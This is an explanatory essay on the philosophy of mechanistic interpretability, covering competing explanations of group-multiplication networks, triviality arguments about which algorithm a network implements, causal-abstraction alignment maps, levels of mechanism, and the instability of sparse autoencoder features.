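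Later that year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation can be illustrated with five cards shuffled twice. Card 1 ends up in fifth place if the first shuffle moves it to some position and the second shuffle moves whatever is in that position to fifth place. A hidden unit can check for this by assigning a number to each shuffle. The first shuffle gets 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where it moves card 1. The second gets the negative of the number for the position it moves to fifth place, so the two numbers cancel exactly when card 1 ends up fifth. The shuffles that all send the same card to the same place form a coset. With 25 such checks, one for each card and final position, the network can identify the combined shuffle without multiplying any four-by-four matrices.

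Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits their coset account. They proved that, for the kind of cosets they observed, a network that scores each candidate by how many cosets it shares with the right answer will produce scores resembling those of the matrix algorithm. They found no sign of look-up tables or of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of the sign representation. They also had evidence that the matrix account did not predict. Almost every hidden unit gave nearly constant values within cosets. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that units also responded to negative sums, accuracy stayed at 100% and the error measure fell. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both left it at 100%, as expected if the units check whether two numbers cancel.

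This was a case of contrastive underdetermination, since two explanations fitted much of the same evidence. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure in the weights that both earlier groups had overlooked. The matrices of the standard representation move five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space onto one another, just as the shuffles move the five items. Each hidden unit's input weights give the position of one such point along a fixed direction as the matrices move it. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have this form exactly when they have both the property that Chughtai and colleagues noticed and the one that Stander and colleagues noticed. Both earlier groups had described individual units correctly, but neither had fully explained how the units combine to produce the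 answer.

Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into proofs about accuracy. For each explanation, a program builds an idealised network that follows it exactly, calculates the margin by which this network prefers the right answer, and calculates how far the real network could differ from it. Where the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. An explanation is good by this measure if the program guarantees a high accuracy while running faster than a check of every input. On 100 networks trained on S5, checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average. The program for the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with a guarantee near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The program for the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, because that explanation does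 not specify the weights closely enough and the program has to assume the worst about whatever an explanation leaves out.

Wu and colleagues do not treat that 0% as a refutation, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves choices, and theirs may have been too pessimistic. This is Duhem's problem again, since the failure could lie in the explanation or in the translation. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence than a low one, because it is a proof about the real network. With interventions, failure seems to be stronger evidence than success. When Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore only weak support for the coset account, although different results could have counted against it.

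The new explanation also drew support from evidence outside any single network, as Laudan and Leplin said a theory could. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another representation that also uses four-by-four matrices. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the standard representation needs a set of only five points, which takes at least 25 hidden units, while the other needs ten points and at least 100 units. The size of this set correctly orders the representations of S5 by how often networks learn them, but matrix size does not.

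Later work has built on both accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset account to networks that add numbers on a clock face, where the cosets are only approximate. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) applies the matrix account to networks that multiply such numbers, and finds that it explains a substantial part of what they learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified network, which squares its sums instead of applying ReLU and sees every possible pair during training, each hidden unit almost surely settles on a single representation. The theorem also shows that the unit's weights take the general form Wu and colleagues found, a vector moved by the matrices and measured along a fixed direction, but it does not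 require the vector to belong to a small set of points.

The underdetermination between the first two accounts was therefore mostly transient. All the weights were available in 2023, so researchers needed the third hypothesis rather than a better instrument to resolve it. This makes it a small example of the problem that Stanford finds in the history of science. But it isn't fully resolved, because Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. In some of the others, the fixed direction varies from unit to unit, and some lack units for certain pairs of points. Wu and colleagues suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum, but they have not shown it.

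## Whether there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs

The dispute over shuffled items moved forward when Wu and colleagues studied the existing weights more closely. Indeterminacy about which algorithm a network runs would be a worse problem, because closer study would not help. Philosophers raised this problem long before anyone tried to interpret a language model, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

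### Rocks, walls and programs

An early answer was that an object carries out a computation if we can match its physical states with the computation's states so that both go through the same sequence. Hilary Putnam, who had proposed something like this in the 1960s, argued in 1988 that any ordinary object meets this condition for any finite machine without inputs. For example, a rock warming up in the sun is in a slightly different physical state every minute. If we call its states in minutes one and three "A" and its states in minutes two and four "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like a machine that alternates between two states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the steps of WordStar, a word-processing program. If Putnam and Searle are right, we learn nothing about an object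 from the fact that it runs a particular program.

David Chalmers replied that a program is more than a sequence of states. A computer would have gone through a different sequence if it had started in a different state or received a different input, whereas the labels on the rock cover only the four minutes that actually happened. So the match must also hold for what would have happened under other conditions. Chalmers noticed that this is not enough, since an object containing something like a clock and a dial can still meet this condition for any finite machine without inputs. He therefore also required the parts to match, using what he called a combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of components. An object implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate part of the object and the parts affect one another as the components do, which an ordinary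 wall is very unlikely to do for WordStar.

### One device, two gates

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock, but some objects still meet them for more than one computation. For example, an electronic device might have two inputs and one output, each at either a low or a high voltage, with the output high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High = true, low = false | High = false, low = true |
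|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The device computes AND under the first labelling and OR under the second. Both labellings are fully consistent with its causal structure, including what it would do on inputs it never receives.

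Oron Shagrir used a related device with three voltage levels in 2001. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as true, the device computes AND. If medium and high both count as true, it computes OR. High means true and low means false in both readings, which differ only in how they classify medium. Shagrir concluded that a system's causal structure can implement several computations at once, and that to say which one it performs, we need to know what its states represent and for which task.

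Later writers have mostly accepted the phenomenon and argued about its importance. Nir Fresco, Jack Copeland and Marty Wolf concluded in 2021 that, except in special cases, a physical system's dynamics do not determine what function it computes. Philippos Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir later pointed out that the literature had conflated the question of how to group physical states, as with the medium voltage, with the question of how to interpret the groups, as with high and low.

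A common reply, which Gualtiero Piccinini has defended, is that a device's surroundings settle the matter. Suppose two sensors each send a high voltage when a door is shut, and a machine starts when the device's output is high. A high input voltage then stands for a shut door, however we label it. We can still describe the device as checking that door 1 is shut AND door 2 is shut, or as checking whether door 1 is open OR door 2 is open. But these descriptions state the same safety rule, so an engineer who knew one would learn nothing from the other. The surroundings also settle Shagrir's case if the next component responds the same way to medium and low voltages.

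This reply carries over to a neural network's inputs and outputs, which usually have settled meanings. An output that stands for "Mary" doesn't also stand for "not Mary". Inside the network, some relabelling remains possible. In the task with two pairs of shapes, for example, two variables can stand for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", or for "the first pair differs" and "the second pair differs". The answer is true whenever the two values agree, so no swap could distinguish the two readings. A realist can accept this, and Méloux and colleagues already treat such relabellings as one explanation.

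The grouping of states is more troublesome. Engineers build digital circuits so that each component responds only to which side of a threshold a voltage is on, so the wiring determines a grouping. Units in a neural network generally don't work like this. In the three-unit XOR network, h1 can be read as OR or as AND, depending on the cut-off. The output unit adds h1 to its sum, so it responds both to the difference between 0 and 1 and to the difference between 1 and 2, and the wiring doesn't determine which cut-off to use.

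### Chalmers's reply in the language of interventions

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take up Chalmers's idea that implementing a computation means mirroring its causal structure, and use causal abstraction to define mirroring. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if we can translate the system's state into new variables without losing information, as we did when we replaced (h1, h2) with (h1 − h2, h2), and then group those variables into sets, one for each variable of the algorithm, so that interventions on a set and on its variable have matching effects. Interchange interventions test whether these effects match. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, which might be only linear functions or every reversible function.

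The account would be too strict without translation, since the network trained on the two pairs of shapes fits the expected algorithm only after researchers rotate its hidden layer. But free translation makes the account surprisingly lax, as Geiger and colleagues show with two circuits for the same task. One circuit checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The other has one part that records whether the first pair matches and another that works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. The output copies that answer. Nothing in this circuit records whether the second pair matches, and the output doesn't depend on the part that records whether the first pair does.

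Even so, a translation can turn the direct circuit into the step-by-step one. The final answer is true exactly when both pairs match or both differ, so comparing it with the first pair's result always recovers the second pair's result. We can therefore replace the part that holds the final answer with this comparison, and in the new variables the circuit looks as if it works step by step. But interventions become strange. To mimic setting "the first pair matches" to true, we have to set the part that holds the first pair's result to true and also rewire the part that holds the final answer so that it depends only on the second pair.

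Most people would say that the direct circuit does not run the step-by-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues accept that it does, in a minimal sense, because the translation gives the correct result for every change we could make to one of the algorithm's variables. They think the intuition against it is about what makes a good explanation. This position is coherent, but it gives up something that realists care about. Geiger and colleagues also list three conditions for an internal state to represent something: it must carry the information, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to get it wrong. The part that records whether the first pair matches fails the second condition, since the output ignores it. To say that the direct circuit represents whether the first pair matches, they have to treat the whole operation of setting and rewiring as the representation.

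Causal abstraction thus makes Chalmers's reply precise but leaves open which translations to permit. His requirement that components correspond to separate parts rules out much less if we can divide the system into parts however we like.

### Any network, any algorithm

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows how much this open choice lets in. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all texts and all digital images of a given size are.
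- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer on every input.

If these assumptions hold, some reversible map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly on every swap, and also on swaps whose source values come from earlier swaps. Sutter and colleagues prove that language models of the usual design meet the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random. They also found no collisions in their small trained network after comparing 1,280,000 inputs. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models, but they cite evidence that it mostly holds in practice.

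The proof amounts to building a look-up table, as a small case shows. If we give input b a weight of 1.1 instead of 1 in both hidden units of the h1/h2 network, the network still computes XOR, but the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) now produce four different pairs of activations, (0, 0), (1.1, 0.1), (1, 0) and (2.1, 1.1), which we number 1 to 4. We want to show that this network runs an algorithm that has a single intermediate variable, "only a", and answers true if that variable is true or if only b is on.

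We can define a map that sends the activations for input 1 to the pair (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Either half of a pair identifies the input, so the left half can represent "only a", which is true when that half is 3, and the right half is spare. A swap takes the left half from the source and the right half from the base. If the base is input 1, (0, 0), and the source is input 3, (1, 0), the swap gives (3, 1), so "only a" and the algorithm's answer become true. No input produces (3, 1), so we can assign it any activations that make the network answer true, such as h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0. If we choose a different, suitable pair of activations for each of the 12 mixed pairs like this one, the map is reversible and passes all 16 swaps.

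We learn nothing about the network from this success, because we wrote the algorithm's answers into the map. The same method would have worked for an algorithm that used "only b", or one that used "at least one input is on". In general there may be infinitely many mixed cases, but there are always enough spare activations for them. Chalmers similarly observed in the 1990s that a device with the right inputs and outputs can count as many different machines if it also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. A layer that gives every input its own activations keeps such a record. Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, and conclude that, with no limit on translations, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task.

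### What happens when researchers train the maps

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and building a look-up table by hand for a language model would be impractical, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find such maps. They compared maps that leave the units as they are, linear maps, and non-linear maps that are small reversible neural networks. They trained each map on swaps and measured IIA on held-out swaps.

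In the first set of experiments, networks with three hidden layers of 16 units learned the task of the two pairs, with each shape given as four numbers. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the first layer well and the third much worse, which seems to show where the computation happens. With non-linear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would score about half because the answer is true or false.

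Indirect object identification gave a more extreme result. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after full training, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If a map makes the algorithm work in a network that can't do the task, the map must be supplying some of the ability.

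Training does not always find a map, however. One candidate algorithm for the task of the two pairs just copied the first shape into its variable. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect one exists. The non-linear map reached over 99% on its training examples when there were only 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1,280,000, most likely because it had too little capacity to memorise so many. Triviality in principle therefore makes success with a powerful map poor evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that every test will succeed.

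The clearest experiment used networks trained to implement a known algorithm. The task gives three pairs of shapes and asks whether the shapes match within both the first and second pairs, or within both the second and third. One algorithm computes "first and second" and "second and third" and combines them with OR. Another computes "first or third" and then checks the second pair. The two always give the same answer. Sutter and colleagues planted each algorithm in a separate network by training designated groups of units to behave like its variables. With linear maps, the planted algorithm scored essentially perfectly in the layer where it was planted, while the unplanted algorithm scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With non-linear maps, the difference almost completely disappeared.

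### Limiting the maps

The obvious repair is to ban the powerful alignment maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about methods that find explanations even in random networks, recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation when many fit the same data, and using richer interventions when a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient. Tests with unrestricted alignment maps already use interventions, and more swaps on the same inputs will not help because the theorem covers them all. The remaining option is to restrict the maps, and most researchers already use only linear ones.

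The way networks compute gives good reasons to prefer linear maps. A unit starts by taking a weighted sum of earlier activations, so if a linear map can read a quantity from a layer, a unit in the next layer could read it too. The look-up table for XOR has no such connection to anything the network does. Linear maps also recovered the planted algorithms. When Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model through training, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly from the start. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests linear maps on six hand-coded networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four do it by sorting and two by counting. Using 100 variants of each network, the study measured how well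 linear maps could convert one network's activations into another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sorting networks scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting networks.

None of this shows that networks store everything linearly. The planted algorithms are an easy test for linear maps, because training put each variable in its own group of units. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store information non-linearly: the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its size gives the symbol's position. A researcher who allowed only linear maps could wrongly conclude that the variable was missing from such a network. In 2025 they knew of no pre-trained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, but this is weaker evidence for linear storage if researchers look mostly with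 linear maps.

Allowing only linear maps can also be too permissive. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps themselves may partly learn the task. The limit rules out the look-up tables, but smaller indeterminacies remain and the explanation still isn't unique. The maps that place OR at h1 and at h1 − h2 are both linear, and the 159 perfect mappings that Méloux and colleagues found for one XOR network didn't mix the units.

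Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who assume linearity may miss what a network does, while those who drop the assumption have no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. The field had the same argument about probes, small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe may learn to compute the property itself rather than find it in the network. Proposed remedies included penalising complex probes and checking how much a probe could memorise, but none settled the argument. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps but admit that they cannot justify this formally, and recommend deciding case by case.

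The limit seems to be a choice by researchers that facts can support or undermine. Once we fix the class of maps and the inputs, whether an algorithm fits is as objective as anything in the field. Before we fix them, the question has no full answer, much as a train has no speed until we say relative to what. This is a concession for a realist, but it isn't the triviality that Putnam and Searle had in mind, because some choices fit the way a network operates much better than others.

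One way to tell them apart is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to find it. Sutter and colleagues did this for indirect object identification by using entirely different names for training and testing. On a Pythia model with random weights, even the complex map now failed. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map scored reasonably well. The maps for random models had apparently depended on the particular names, which did not show up in the usual test with new sentences but familiar names. Testing on new names is better than banning non-linear maps because it rejected the spurious fit without rejecting non-linear storage.

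Geiger and colleagues would put this kind of generalisation at the centre of explanation. If a child solves the two-pairs task step by step, we can expect the child to succeed when arrows replace some of the shapes, because the child only has to see whether two arrows match and can otherwise follow the same procedure. A contrived translation supports no such prediction. Geiger and colleagues report that locating variables with linear maps has helped to predict how language models handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison that switches from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

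Generalisation can't always settle which algorithm a network runs. XOR on 0s and 1s has only four inputs, so after 16 swaps there are no new cases to test. We can feed in 0.8, as in the earlier example, but we have to decide whether 0.8 is part of the task. Geiger and colleagues note that the boundaries of most tasks are vague in this way, and expect the right limits on maps to differ between kinds of system and between tasks. A researcher who cares only about the four inputs may therefore have good reason to accept a different map, and so a different algorithm, from one who wants to know what the network will do after further training.

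## How several mechanistic explanations can be true together

Biologists often have several compatible explanations of the same phenomenon. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience have worked out in some detail why such explanations can all be true. If their reasoning also applies to neural networks, some explanations that seem to conflict are compatible.

### Every mechanism is a mechanism for something

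*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing condition. For example, when one neuron signals to another, it releases neurotransmitter molecules, which cross a small gap and bind to receptors on the second neuron, changing its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, crossing and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the molecules reach the receptors only if the two cells are close together. In the h1/h2 network, the entities are the units, their activities are adding inputs and setting negative sums to zero, and the weights determine how the units are connected.

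A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), relevance to the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. For example, the three-unit XOR network outputs h1 + h3 − 4 × h2. If we want to explain how it outputs exactly 2 on the input (0, 1), both h1 and h3 belong to the mechanism, because each contributes 1. Either one is enough to explain how the output ends up above one half.

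A mistake about the phenomenon being explained can make the whole explanation wrong. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* gives the example of Galen, the ancient physician, who thought the heart moved clean blood past waste-carrying blood and so took its central wall to be a filter. No one could identify what the heart's muscles were doing until William Harvey compared the heart to a pump.

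Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that human convention partly and unavoidably determines where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type. For instance, the 30 recurrent networks that He and colleagues trained carried the running answer in two, three or four units. Whether they all have the same type of mechanism depends on whether we care about the number of units.

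On the default view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people choose which phenomenon to explain, but the phenomenon has to exist, and there is a fact about which parts contribute to it. A mechanism's structure also constrains how we divide it into parts. Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems consist of groups of components that interact strongly within the group and weakly outside it. We can ignore these groups, but our explanations will then be much more complicated. Simon expected to find such groups in evolved systems because damage to one group leaves the rest working. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together and usually doesn't involve damage, so there is probably less reason to expect clean divisions in a network.

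### Mechanisms inside mechanisms

A part of a mechanism can have a mechanism of its own. A neuron's firing is a single step in the explanation of a reflex, and the opening and closing of channels in the neuron's membrane explains the firing. Mechanists say that one thing is at a lower level than another if the first is a working part of the second. Levels in this sense exist only within a particular mechanism, so there is no answer to whether a squid's ion channels are at the same level as an oak's leaves.

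Explanations at different levels don't compete, because a whole and its parts are not separate causes. When light changes the pigment in the eye's cone cells, that change is part of the eye's response to light, not a separate cause of it. Similarly, the rise of h2 to 1 on the input (1, 1) is part of how the XOR network detects that both inputs are on.

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the mechanist account to deep networks and notes that practical considerations and people's interests determine the lowest level of description. Interpretability researchers usually stop at weights and activations, but a chip designer would want to go down to transistors.

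*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if a mechanism's function depends on our perspective, its levels must too. Neurons signal mostly across synapses, but they also affect each other through the electric fields around them, which is called ephaptic coupling. According to the paper, the mechanism for ephaptic coupling cuts across the levels of the mechanism for synaptic firing. So a neuroscientist who asks a different question about the same tissue may need a different hierarchy, rather than a different place in the same one. This is a problem for people who think that levels exist in nature independently of our perspective, but the explanations of synaptic firing and ephaptic coupling can still both be true.

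The philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell calls her version of the view integrative pluralism. In *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, Mitchell (2023) argues that every useful model leaves something out, and that one model often leaves out what another describes. Physicists who model how a protein folds treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe the water more realistically but ignore the other molecules in a cell, which biologists include. Some of these models would contradict each other if read literally, but their statements about water are deliberate simplifications, and the models capture different influences on the same process. Explanations therefore count as incompatible only if they have the same target and make the same kind of simplification.

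Mitchell also argues that scientists working on different questions can't ignore one another. Many biologists treat how a behaviour evolved as a separate question from what it is good for, how it develops and what triggers it. In *Why integrative pluralism?*, Mitchell replies that the processes interact, so an answer at one level can be wrong because it neglects another. Deulofeu and Suárez (2023) disagree with her in *Pluralism and complexity without integration?*, arguing that integration shouldn't always be the main aim. Even if they are right, the different accounts still have to be consistent because, as Mitchell says, they describe one world.

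### Three true descriptions of a network that adds

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. It is written (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to do modular addition and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. The networks represent each number as an angle on a circle and add numbers by adding their angles.

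With p = 7, each step from one number to the next is a seventh of a full turn, which we call w. Let a be 5 and b be 4, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2. The number 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97, and 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. A standard identity gives the cosine of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22

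A similar identity gives a sine of 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of the angle that represents 2. No step has to subtract 7, because a full turn returns to the same angle.

The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right answer. It does the same with waves that go round the circle two or more times as fast, and adds up the scores.

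| Candidate c | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With only the first wave, 1 and 3 score just 0.38 below the right answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes this weakness and explains that networks overcome it by using several frequencies at once. Adding the second wave increases the lead to 1.60. With seven numbers, there is only one more distinct frequency, and adding it would give the right answer a score of 3 and every wrong answer −0.5. In the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights and activations contained three to eight frequencies.

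We can therefore describe such a network by its weights, by the waves it computes, or by the function (a + b) mod p, and all three descriptions can be true. They roughly match the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in his 1982 book *Vision*. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. His example was a cash register, which adds prices by working on decimal digits in a certain order, using either metal wheels or electronics. The function and the waves are more and less abstract descriptions of one process, whereas the mechanists' levels relate parts to wholes, as a neuron is part of a reflex.

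The descriptions are useful for different things. We can use the function to get the right answer at once, the weights to predict exactly what will happen if we change one connection, and the waves to explain why 1 and 3 would be the most likely mistakes if the network lost its second wave. The waves also helped Nanda and colleagues explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, apparently suddenly, starts to get new ones right. They measured the waves during training and found that the network builds its circuit gradually and then removes what it has memorised. The weights contain this information too, but nobody would notice it in a long list of numbers.

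The wave description is also the easiest to get wrong. Anyone can read off the weights, and a computer can check the function on every pair of inputs, but as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a network need not literally implement the formula that explains the task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), which studies networks that draw a picture of the answer, argues that besides showing a wave-like pattern, the network should combine a factor from a with a factor from b, as the identity above does. It found the separate factors in the output of the attention layer and the products in the next layer.

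The waves can also be hard to find. Researchers who used ordinary waves to analyse networks trained on modular multiplication found all the frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses waves over exponents instead, and with these we can see that a network that multiplies works like a clock. In mod 7, for example, multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents, because any number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The numbers 2 and 6 are 3² and 3³, and their product, 12, leaves a remainder of 5, which is 3⁵. A researcher can therefore miss a true intermediate description of a network by analysing it in the wrong terms.

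### Against the One True Decomposition

Interpretability researchers often talk as if a network had one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues criticize this idea of "the One True Decomposition", quoting other researchers on the search for "the true, disentangled features" and on "carving neural networks at their joints". They reply that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules without thinking that one of these is the real level. The most important level depends on the researcher's goal, and the divisions of a network that help to control its outputs may not be the best for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues also think that philosophy can help to distinguish real empirical obstacles from apparent ones that come from how researchers frame their explanations.

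Kästner and Crook are more interested in getting the levels to fit together. They want explanations of a whole system, and recommend three strategies from the life sciences. Decomposition divides a behaviour into smaller tasks, localisation assigns each task to a part of the system, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what researchers have learned. In their example, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found units that respond to curves. Olah's team traced the connections back through the early layers, where simple edge detectors feed units for lines and short curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit involves about 50,000 weights. To rule out that the units detect particular curved objects, the team showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fillings. They also set the weights of a new curve detector by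 hand, following the algorithm they had found, and it responded much like the original.

The curve detectors show how true descriptions at different levels can support one another. A curve detector helps explain how the network recognises an object, and is itself the thing to be explained when we ask how it detects curves. If the hand-built version had behaved differently from the original, the lower-level explanation would have been wrong, however useful it was.

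### Features that split and features that don't come back

Williams and colleagues' main example of a misplaced worry comes from sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the activation space that each represent one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the activations from them. It is trained to reconstruct accurately while keeping all but a few latents at zero. Each latent has its own direction, and the autoencoder approximates any activation as a weighted sum of a few of these directions. Researchers treat the latents as candidate features in the sense of vehicles, and guess their content from the texts that activate them.

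The researcher chooses how many latents an autoencoder has. In a larger autoencoder, several specific latents often replace a single general one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, separate latents for commas, question marks and brackets might replace one for punctuation. If there were one true list of features, we would have to ask which size of autoencoder produces it. Williams and colleagues think this question may be mistaken, and that the shorter and longer lists may both be fine.

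Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sparse autoencoder's latents form a complete list of indivisible units. They first inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, or swapped them for the smaller one's latents. Some of the larger one's latents captured information that the smaller one had missed, so the smaller list was incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the directions of the larger one's latents. Many of these latents broke down into combinations, so they were not indivisible. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The components often resembled latents from a smaller autoencoder. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to look for other methods if they want complete and indivisible units, or to choose the autoencoder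 size that suits their task.

These results fit pluralism, but they fit the picture of nested mechanisms poorly. If the larger autoencoder worked at a lower level, its latents should be parts of the smaller one's latents, but the latent for Einstein is made up of more general ones. The relation is closer to that between a species and its genus, or between the waves and (a + b) mod p. People can reasonably classify at either degree of detail, as long as they don't claim their list is the only one.

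Differences between training runs are harder to accommodate. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders of the same size on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features across seeds. The same problem occurred in three language models, on two datasets and with several types of autoencoder. An older type was more stable across seeds than TopK, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents. Differences in how many latents were active did not explain the gap in stability.

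People with different questions can use autoencoders of different sizes, such as a small one for a general list of features and a large one for a detailed list. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seeds have the same target, size and training objective, so a person's question gives no reason to choose one over the other. Pluralism about levels therefore gives no reason to expect them to disagree.

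The lists don't necessarily contradict each other, however, as long as none is taken to be complete. If each seed finds only a sample of a larger stock of features, all the latents could be genuine. But an autoencoder also describes what each activation consists of. If one seed reconstructs an activation from latents A and B and another from C and D, both sums can be accurate, but the claim that the network built the activation out of A and B competes with the claim that it built it out of C and D. Paulo and Belrose therefore call the features a pragmatically useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model really uses.

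Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it appears from the 30% figure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely a latent similar to each one was to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder. Most of an autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions came from latents that reappeared. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording. The paper also tested an artificial example with known features. When a feature occupied several dimensions, autoencoders with different seeds learned the same space but different directions within it.

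One mapmaker can describe a field by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and north-west. Every position in one system can be converted into the other, just as (h1, h2) can be converted into (h1 − h2, h2). Where the results from different seeds differ in this way, it is better to treat the whole space as the feature than to accept both lists of directions, because the choice of directions was an accident of training. This requires evidence that the spaces match, which a good reconstruction doesn't provide. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that autoencoders can behave alike without finding the same features.

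### Where the pluralism stops

Mitchell thinks many models of how insect colonies divide up their work can be legitimate, because they describe causes that operate in some species and not in others. Genetic differences between workers matter in honeybees, for example, whereas most ant colonies have very little genetic diversity. But she thinks there is only one true integrated explanation for honeybees, so people who propose different ones are competing. Mechanists similarly distinguish a description of how a system could produce a phenomenon from a description of how it does, although they allow that the accuracy needed depends on the context.

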